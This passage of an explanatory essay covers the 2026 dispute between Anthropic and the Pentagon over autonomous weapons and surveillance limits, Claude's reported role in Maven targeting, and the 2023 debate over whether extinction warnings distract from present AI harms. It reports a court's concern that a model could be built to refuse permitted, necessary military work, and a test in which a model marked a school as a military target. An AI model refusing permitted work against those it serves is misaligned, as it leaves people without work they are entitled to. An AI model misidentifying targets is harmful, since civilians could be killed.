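Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons because current models were "simply not reliable enough" to choose and attack targets alone, and because nobody had yet developed proper oversight for them. *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says* (Shah, 2026) quotes a person close to Anthropic, who explained that the models behave unpredictably in new situations. In a weapon, that could mean killing friendly troops or escalating a conflict by accident. Amodei did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. He called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy and thought that fully autonomous ones might one day be necessary too. He offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but it did not accept.

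On surveillance, he worried instead that the technology would work too well. American agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but an AI system could combine millions of them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Because this is legal, a promise to obey the law would not prevent it.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, and that it wanted only the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Michael later told the court that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. This is a serious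 objection to asking permission case by case, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company to decide, but a weaker objection to a fixed exclusion, which commanders can plan around.

The Pentagon could apparently have signed a contract excluding such weapons if it did not want them, but the two sides would still have had to agree on which weapons the exclusion covered. Suppose an officer approves an attack on any armoured vehicle within a certain valley during the next hour, and software finds the vehicles and fires. The Pentagon could say that a person was involved, while Anthropic could say that the software had selected the targets. Under "all lawful purposes", the Pentagon's own lawyers would decide. Its 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase open to wide interpretation. The Pentagon can also rewrite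 a directive, so Anthropic had reason to want a limit that did not depend on Pentagon policy.

On the day of the deadline, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he shared Anthropic's "red lines", according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). Within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that OpenAI at first accepted the Pentagon's demand and added limits on surveillance only after a backlash from the public and its own staff. Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the agreement.

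### The "supply chain risk" label

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the label and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

The formal letter arrived on 4 March and was much narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that the letter affected customers only when they used Claude directly in their Pentagon contracts. A bank that sold services to the army, for example, could still use Claude for its other clients. On the morning the letter arrived, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

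The Pentagon had applied the label under two separate laws, which is why Anthropic could win in one court and lose in another:

| | First law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Second law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Early ruling | 26 March: suspended the label | 8 April: left the label in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: struck the label down | 25 September: upheld the label by two votes to one |

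In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found in March that the government had probably violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. She called it an "Orwellian notion" that disagreeing with the government could make an American company a potential saboteur, as The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports. But Lin (2026) also said the Pentagon didn't have to use Claude and could switch suppliers. In August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no evidence that the government believed Anthropic would do so. The government was even discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, the company's powerful new model for cybersecurity.

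The judges in Washington first declined to suspend the second label while the case continued. They thought that forcing the military to keep dealing with an unwanted supplier during a war would be worse than a limited financial risk to one company, according to the text of the order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). At the hearing in May, Judge Karen Henderson called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", as Whitford (2026) reports in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*.

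Henderson dissented in September, but her two colleagues upheld the label. They had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that the second law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted.

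Lin found that Anthropic can't alter or shut down Claude after delivering it, which rules out Michael's suggestion that the company might disable it during an operation. The judges in Washington were concerned instead with what Anthropic builds into the model before delivery. That worry is more realistic, though the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new model before using it and would probably find many of its refusals.

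On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, arguing that it had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could cover every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

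The disagreement may also have widened. On 20 November, Michael complained on CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). These limits are much broader than the two Anthropic defended in February. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Anthropic announced rules on 8 October that forbid using Claude to build targeting software or turn drones into weapons. Michael may have had these rules in mind.

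### What the military used Claude for

Amodei's February statement listed intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the military's uses of Claude. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that Claude worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent. She said it sat on top of other software, summarised large amounts of information and had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon.

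Some of that other software helps choose targets. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) cites two people who said Palantir had used Claude to build parts of its Maven Smart System, which supplies armed forces with intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. McNamee, a journalist at Capital Brief, relayed a Washington Post report that Maven, with Claude built into it, was identifying and ranking targets in Iran in real time.

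The evidence for Claude's part in targeting comes from unnamed sources, but Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, confirmed that the military was using Anthropic's products in the war. He said in mid-March that it would take more than a month to start replacing them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The Pentagon meanwhile gave Maven a more permanent place in its budget and plans by making it a "program of record." This status makes it easier for the whole military to adopt Maven, according to Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026).

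None of this work broke Anthropic's rule against autonomous weapons, as long as a person approved each strike. Although Claude could not fire weapons, it could apparently influence which target an officer considered first.

### How software shapes a strike that a person approves

A decision-support system gathers data and proposes targets or plans, while a person formally decides. To propose targets, it might combine satellite images, drone video and intercepted messages, pick out objects that look military, and rank them. An officer then sees a list of proposals with some of the evidence for each. The officer can reject any of them, but will probably never look at the places the software left out and may not know that an image is several years old.

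A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the human review. An area contains 10,000 buildings, of which 100 are military. The software correctly flags 95 of those, but also flags 99 of the 9,900 civilian buildings, or 1 per cent. It has classified about 99 per cent of all the buildings correctly, yet more than half of its 194 proposed targets are wrong. An officer who has to check them all in an eight-hour shift gets about two and a half minutes for each. Even though a person approves every strike, an officer who catches nine out of ten mistakes will still approve strikes on about 10 civilian buildings, and one who catches only half will approve strikes on about 50.

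People also tend to trust machines too much, which researchers call automation bias. Kahn, who studies it, worried that the risk would rise for a while after the Pentagon replaced Claude. Staff had learned from experience which of Claude's answers to double-check, and they would keep looking for its typical mistakes while the new model made different ones.

One of the worst incidents of the war came on 28 February, the day after Anthropic's deadline, when an American strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Bloomberg reported in September that bad intelligence, outdated images and too much reliance on AI had played a part, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. Some personnel had reportedly depended too heavily on Maven to select targets. Palantir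 replied that it was not responsible for the data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

In November the testing company Vals gave AI models public satellite photographs of the site, taken in 2024 and 2025, and asked them to mark military targets. A wall had separated the school from the neighbouring military compound for years. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 per cent of its attempts, while OpenAI's three models never marked it. Anthropic called the results unacceptable. They support Amodei's claim that such models are too unreliable to choose targets alone, though they do not show that Claude had anything to do with the strike. The same unreliability is also a problem for decision support, because an officer in a hurry may accept a bad suggestion.

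If Bloomberg's account is correct, people selected the target but relied too heavily on a machine, so a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have prevented the strike.

### The criticism that the killer robot hides this software

Reynolds had argued in 2023 that talk of Terminators draws attention away from software of this kind. *AI, Automation, and War* (2025), a study by the sociologist Anthony King based on 123 interviews, supports this argument. He concludes that armed forces use AI mainly to process data for intelligence, planning and targeting, and that it helps human commanders instead of replacing them. In his view, the important change is the growing partnership between armed forces and technology companies. Anthropic's dispute fits this account, since the Pentagon had come to depend so heavily on a commercial supplier that a single question about a raid alarmed its leaders.

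Interviews are a good way to learn how people use a system day to day, but they are less reliable on secret programmes, and officers have reason to emphasise that humans remain in control. King's evidence also describes armed forces before 2026, so it can't show that commanders will keep the same role as the software improves.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, questions the promise that AI makes war more precise. In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020), she distinguishes between a weapon's accuracy in hitting its designated target and the accuracy of the decision that the target is legitimate. Better guidance improves only the first. A missile that lands within a metre of the chosen coordinates is precise in the military's sense even if it hits a school. Defenders of targeting software can reply that it should also improve identification by combining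 more evidence than a person could read. That is possible, but counting direct hits would not prove it. Armed forces would have to investigate whom they had killed and publish the results.

In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue that policymakers have focused on the hypothetical danger that chatbots will help someone build biological or chemical weapons, and have neglected the use of the same models for military surveillance and targeting. They are also concerned that companies train these models on huge amounts of public text, which includes personal information and which an enemy could deliberately contaminate. Khlaaf and her colleagues suggest that armed forces may have to keep their systems separate from commercial models altogether.

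Their proposal would have ruled out the arrangement that Anthropic and the Pentagon were both trying to preserve. They also identify a different supply chain risk from the one in Hegseth's letter. He was worried about a disloyal supplier, but contaminated training data could affect a loyal supplier's model too, and replacing Claude with an OpenAI model would not remove that danger. A separate military model would be safer in this respect but probably less capable, because it would have much less data to learn from.

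*Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) criticises the vocabulary on both sides. It argues that writers should name the system they mean, because "military AI" covers many kinds of system with different weaknesses, and an objection to one may not apply to another. This advice is useful in the dispute over Claude, where automation bias is a reason to worry about Maven but not about a drone that attacks without human approval. A rule that a person must approve each attack would prohibit the drone but would not change Maven.

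### Evidence that autonomous weapons are also real

Autonomous weapons already exist. Since the 1990s, Israel has had the Harpy, a drone that searches for radar transmitters and dives into them without further instructions.

In the best-known case involving a more versatile weapon, it is uncertain whether the weapon attacked autonomously. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that drones and other weapons, including the Turkish Kargu-2, had hunted down convoys of forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar as they retreated from Tripoli, Libya, in 2020. The Kargu-2 is a small helicopter drone with an explosive charge, and according to the panel its users had programmed it to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that the drones were working in that mode when they attacked, or that they killed anyone, though many newspapers took the Libyan case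 as the first time a robot had killed people without human direction. The manufacturer, STM, said that the drone can't attack unless an operator presses a button.

The evidence from Ukraine is stronger, but most of it concerns partial autonomy. Jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot just before impact. With terminal guidance, the pilot selects a target on a screen, and onboard software follows it for the last few hundred metres, even if the link fails. This is not full autonomy, because a person still chooses the target. Kateryna Bondar (2025), in a report for the think tank CSIS on Ukraine's use of AI in war, found that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, the number of drones needed for each hit falls from about seven to fewer than two.

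An advantage of that size gives armies a strong reason to automate more of the attack, whatever their view of autonomous weapons. The next step would be to let the drone find its own target when jamming cuts off the pilot's view. That would not require a frontier model such as Claude, because a small program that recognises vehicles can run on the drone itself. Anthropic's refusal therefore does little to slow the development of autonomous drones.

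Its exclusion could matter more for software used further from the front line. Hegseth's January memorandum includes a project to develop AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. An agent that carried out all those steps, and ordered a drone that needed no pilot to attack, would be an autonomous weapon built from decision-support software.

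## The 2023 letter calling for a pause and the charge of distraction from present harms

Reynolds and Khlaaf complained that hypothetical dangers draw attention away from the targeting software that armies already use. Critics of the AI industry similarly say that warnings that advanced AI could wipe out humanity distract people from the damage AI does now. This complaint became prominent in spring 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training more powerful models for six months.

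### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that had released "Slaughterbots", dated its letter 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI launched GPT-4. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for a public, verifiable pause that included all the main developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the developers didn't agree quickly.

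During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check that companies followed them. The signatories were not asking for a halt to all AI research. They also wanted permanent measures, including new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks to identify synthetic media, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

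The letter raised four dangers. Machines flooding the media with propaganda and the automation of jobs were already familiar concerns in 2023. The other two were nonhuman minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and the loss of control of civilisation. The letter cited Microsoft's *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* as evidence that AI was becoming competitive with people at general tasks.

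The letter eventually collected 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, but no leading laboratory paused. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, pointed out in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. This was a practical problem because nobody can verify a pause without an agreed way to measure a model's power.

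### The answer from the "Stochastic Parrots" authors

Mitchell had another reason to object. As evidence of the risks, the letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper she had written with the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and another colleague. The title refers to language models as programs that string together likely words without understanding them. "Stochastic Parrots" warned about biased training data, environmental harm and people mistaking fluent text for thought, not about machines with humanlike intelligence.

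They replied on 31 March in a statement published by DAIR (2023), the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru had founded. They wrote that the letter focused on imaginary "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the harm that AI systems were already causing. They named three kinds of harm: companies exploiting workers and taking huge amounts of data to make products that enriched a few people; synthetic media reproducing oppression and damaging the supply of reliable information; and power becoming concentrated in a few hands, which made inequality worse. They wanted a say for the people most affected, such as migrants under automated border surveillance and workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems.

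The four authors also pointed out that the letter listed eugenics among technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects, although eugenics had done real harm since the nineteenth century. They wanted regulation requiring companies to label synthetic media, document their training data and model designs, and answer for what their products generate.

DAIR exaggerated when it said the Future of Life Institute's letter addressed "none" of the present harms. The letter mentioned propaganda and asked for watermarks and liability, two measures close to what DAIR wanted. DAIR's four authors acknowledged that they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations. But the letter did not mention exploited workers or the use of other people's data, and its main demand, a six-month pause on training larger models, would have left every existing product in use.

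### How the charge spread

In May 2023 leading AI scientists and chief executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The following month *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the editorial as arguing that talk of doomsday encouraged nations to race each other and let a small group of technology executives dominate the debate about regulation.

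The philosopher Huw Price criticised the editorial in *Big bang, low bar* and, with the historian Matthew Connelly, in *Nature and the machines*. Price and Connelly objected that the editors had not considered what would happen if they were wrong. If the danger is imaginary, worrying about it wastes some time and money, but if it is real, ignoring it could mean losing everything. This is a good reason not to dismiss a danger just because it seems unlikely, but it doesn't settle how much attention the danger should get, since the same reasoning would apply to any sufficiently terrible possibility, however remote.

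Alex Hanna, director of research at DAIR, and Bender made a fuller case in the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. They called the voluntary promises AI companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023 toothless, and accused company laboratories of justifying such posturing with pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Their examples of junk science included Microsoft's *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which the pause letter had cited as evidence.

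Their article's claim that language models could not reason has held up poorly, since AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics by 2026. The harms they listed don't depend on that claim, because a face-recognition program can get an innocent person arrested whether or not a chatbot can reason. But this progress somewhat weakens their description of dangerous future machines as a fantasy, because such machines are harder to dismiss as AI becomes more capable.

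Bender was still making the charge in May 2026. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her telling the BBC that companies point to future dangers and say "look over here" to distract from environmental destruction and the exploitation of labour.

### Two documented harms

The critics' statement and article do not quantify these harms, but investigators have measured some of them. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) credits journalists with helping to expose two well-known cases in the United States and the Netherlands.

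The American case concerns COMPAS, a program that courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica checked its scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, against whether they reoffended over the next two years. Among the people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9 per cent of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5 per cent of white defendants.

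The company that made COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both statements can be true. Suppose 50 out of 100 people in one group reoffend and 20 out of 100 in another, and a "high risk" label is correct 60 per cent of the time in both. If the program gives the label to 60 people in the first group and 20 in the second, it wrongly labels 24 of the 50 people in the first group who do not reoffend (48 per cent), but only 8 of the 80 in the second (10 per cent). Whoever uses the program has to decide which kind of equal treatment matters more.

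In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud between 2005 and 2019 and told many of them to repay tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it used a self-learning program to help choose which claims to check, and the program treated the lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk. Some of the accusations predated the program, and harsh repayment rules caused much of the harm. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

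The critics claim that warnings like those in the pause letter make harms like these harder to stop. The 2023 warnings can't have caused these particular harms, because officials were using both programs years before the letter.

### The argument in steps

The distraction argument can take this form:

1. Public concern, press coverage, research money and lawmakers' time are all limited.
2. Warnings about future machines use up some of each.
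3. At least part of what they use would otherwise have gone to present harms.
4. Present harms do more damage when they get less attention.
5. Therefore, warnings about future machines make present harms worse.

Few people would dispute the first two premises. The fourth is plausible, since the Dutch authorities stopped only after journalists and members of parliament took up the parents' cause. Most of the dispute is about the third. A newspaper that prints an article about extinction may drop one about face recognition, but it may instead drop one about football. It may even print more about face recognition because its readers have become interested in AI.

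Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument differently, as a claim that talk of existential risk has four effects that distract from present harms: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. They examine whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would divert attention. They accept, for instance, that investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear about AI.

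They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which gives him an interest in that conclusion. But much of their evidence is public, and other researchers have tested parts of the argument independently.

### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the most direct test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

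One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about its present dangers, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used real news items but had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened. February's participants rated only capability and May's only likelihood and impact, while June's rated all three. These are the effects of reading about existential risk:

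| What participants rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| The same | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| The same | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

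An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so at the usual 5 per cent threshold, about three or four would seem to succeed by chance even if the headlines had no effect (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5).

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe. Distraction from present harms would appear as negative numbers in the last four rows, which contain only one. In May, participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, which just missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). That result alone would give the critics some support, but the larger experiment in June did not reproduce it. The published figures for June imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so any fall in the perceived likelihood or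 impact of present harms was probably no more than about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

Participants in June also thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the potential impact of both about equally.

These results have limits even as evidence about individuals. Participants read a few headlines once, whereas the public, including the control group, had been reading about extinction for years. Participants also rated each item on a separate scale, so they could call every problem serious without choosing between them. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes accordingly says only that the discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

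A test that did force people to choose found that warnings of extinction have little appeal. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wanted to know which messages about AI would make people sign a petition or contact a politician. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 15 random sets of four messages and asked them to pick the most and least compelling message in each set.

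Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Three messages per theme is a small sample, and one unpopular sentence about an AI therapist lowered the overall result for mental health. Better wording might therefore help existential risk too, but its poor results across so many groups suggest that wording was not the only problem.

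Trippenbach and colleagues also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023 but remained very rare. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents blamed a chatbot. If warnings of extinction attract so little public interest, they can hardly divert much of it from present harms.

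Trippenbach and his colleagues believe the existential risk is real, but they recommend campaigning on jobs and children instead. They hope this will produce rules, such as independent audits, that also protect against catastrophe. Critics could see this as using present harms to serve another cause, but such a campaign would draw attention to those harms rather than distract from them.

### Press coverage

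Journalists write far more about other risks of AI than about extinction. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Using a language model, they identified negative effects of AI in 16,312 of the articles and grouped these effects into six categories. What they call societal risks appeared in 50.6 per cent of those articles, and existential risks in 7.24 per cent. So even if every article about existential risk had replaced one about a present harm, this would have affected only about 7 per cent of the articles on AI's negative effects.

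Their companion study of six countries, which uses different categories, found that socioeconomic and environmental risks got the most coverage overall. In the United States, right-leaning outlets wrote most about criminals and other malicious users of AI.

However, counting articles gives a front-page story the same weight as a short item on an inside page. The sample also leaves out articles behind paywalls, and an average over almost three years could hide a few weeks in 2023 when coverage of extinction displaced everything else. A better test would track coverage of present harms month by month and check whether it fell when coverage of extinction rose.

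### Research money

The evidence about money is thinner. Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald of whether the sudden interest in existential risk had hurt work on present harms. He found that interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown, judging by Google searches, and that foundations were still funding organisations that work on present harms. Grunewald worked in AI governance and felt closer to the people worried about extinction, and he considered each piece of his evidence weak on its own.

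Some of those organisations received more money than before. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. Ford's support for DAIR rose from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

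This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in funding, but a few grants can't show what happened to research overall. Foundations also decide on grants months in advance, so the awards of August 2023 may reflect priorities set before the pause letter. A proper test of the argument would add up spending on both kinds of work over several years and estimate how much money research on present harms would have received without the warnings.

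The two fields also have largely separate researchers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that more than 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. Safety projects are therefore less likely to be drawing large numbers of established ethics researchers away from their work. The fields could still be competing for students and new grants, which a study of co-authorship would not show.

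### Lawmakers' time

The critics' best example is the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of its four round tables on risk covered misuse of frontier models (the most capable models of the time), unpredictable advances in their abilities, and loss of control over them. Only one covered their effects on society. Chinasa Okolo, a Brookings Institution researcher who attended, says in Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* that the main conversations left out harm to data labellers, the workers who prepare the material AI systems learn from.

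Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international meeting naturally concentrates on global dangers, just as climate summits discuss global warming more than air pollution. This explains why the summit did not spend long on one country's benefits system. Their reply is a weaker answer to Okolo, because data labelling is an international industry in which companies in rich countries often hire workers in poor ones.

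National politicians have paid more attention to present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days before the summit, covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. One of his objections was that the bill ignored smaller systems that might be just as dangerous. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan had once accepted the distraction argument, but he said after Hoes and Gilardi published their study that he had been wrong. He thought campaigners for AI safety and AI ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's order, although they were generally unwilling to work together.

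President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His administration wanted faster AI development and fewer rules, so it is hard to blame people who warn about extinction for this setback to work on present harms.

A committee of Britain's House of Lords has also warned that exaggerated fears for human survival must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The near-term dangers the committee listed were cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. It did not include the exploitation of data workers, which is central to DAIR's case, so politicians can agree that fears of extinction are a distraction and still overlook the people the critics most want to protect.

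Researchers are beginning to measure which AI risks governments address. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) uses a project based at MIT that scored more than 1,000 AI laws and other documents on how thoroughly each deals with 24 kinds of risk. Such scores can show which subjects lawmakers have neglected, but not their reasons for doing so.

### The version that survives

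*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, treats Hoes and Gilardi's findings as evidence against the simple idea that individuals get distracted, but says they leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise. It points out that a survey experiment can detect a change in what people think, but not in whom a minister invites to a meeting or how an agency spends its budget. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

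The critics could therefore drop the claim about public opinion and focus on institutions. For example, a government worried about extinction might set up an AI office with 100 staff and assign all of them to test whether frontier models could escape control or help someone build a weapon. Nobody would be left to audit the program that decides which parents to investigate for benefit fraud. Even if the public stayed as concerned about unfair software, newspapers covered it as much as before, and no existing budget shrank, the parents would be worse off than if 30 of the 100 staff had been auditors.

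This version is consistent with all the evidence from surveys, newspapers and grants. It is also difficult to prove, because without the warnings the government might have hired 100 auditors or created no office at all. If it would have created no office, the warnings took nothing from the parents, and the new office could later hire auditors. Comparing the staff, budgets and hearings of governments that took the warnings more and less seriously would help show which outcome is more common.

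Swoboda and colleagues accept that distraction could happen if companies talked only about abstract future systems and played down current harm, or if a law placed duties on developers only once their models reached certain future abilities. Such a law would never apply to a program like COMPAS. They also mention a technical conflict, since someone worried about bias may want developers to clean up their training data, while someone worried about extinction may think that does nothing to prevent it.

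In other cases the same measure serves both purposes. Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, two AI researchers, argued in *Time* magazine that work on current problems could also help to prevent extinction (*AI Poses Doomsday Risks*). The Future of Life Institute took a similar position in October 2023, when it joined the youth group Encode Justice in calling for American laws against both current and future harms. Independent audits and liability for developers would also suit both sides. The two sides do have to compete over whom an office hires or which systems a law covers. Even then, showing that attention has moved away from present harms doesn't show that the move was a mistake. That depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much the extra work would reduce the risk.

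## The AI Now Institute's case that the term serves commercial interests

Hanna and Bender accused AI companies of steering regulators towards imaginary dangers, but they said less about what the companies gain from it. *AI's False Gods*, the first chapter of the AI Now Institute's 2025 report on the AI industry, addresses that question. The institute is an American research organisation that opposes the concentration of power in large technology companies. Much of the chapter's evidence comes from *AI Generated Business*, a history of OpenAI's finances and publicity by the technology journalist Brian Merchant, which the institute published in December 2024.

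Both works argue that the term serves commercial interests. The AI Now Institute claims that talk of AGI attracts investment, makes the industry's present course look inevitable, excuses its costs, delays regulation, and gives AI companies authority over fields in which other people have practical expertise. Some of these claims have much better support than others.

### Investment

In the spring of 2019 an interviewer asked Sam Altman how OpenAI planned to make money. He answered that the company had "no idea", but had made investors a "soft promise" that once it built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. The audience laughed, but Altman insisted he believed it. Merchant concludes that the prospect of AGI took the place of a business plan.

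The size of the market for a product normally limits what a start-up is worth. A machine that could do almost any work would have no such limit, so even a small chance of building one can justify a huge investment. A 1 per cent chance of earning $10 trillion has an expected value of $100 billion. If the chance is 0.01 per cent, the expected value is only $1 billion, and nobody can show which figure is right. The AI Now Institute adds that companies expect more data and computing power to bring AGI closer, so the promise of AGI also justifies buying more chips, which favours the few companies that can already afford them.

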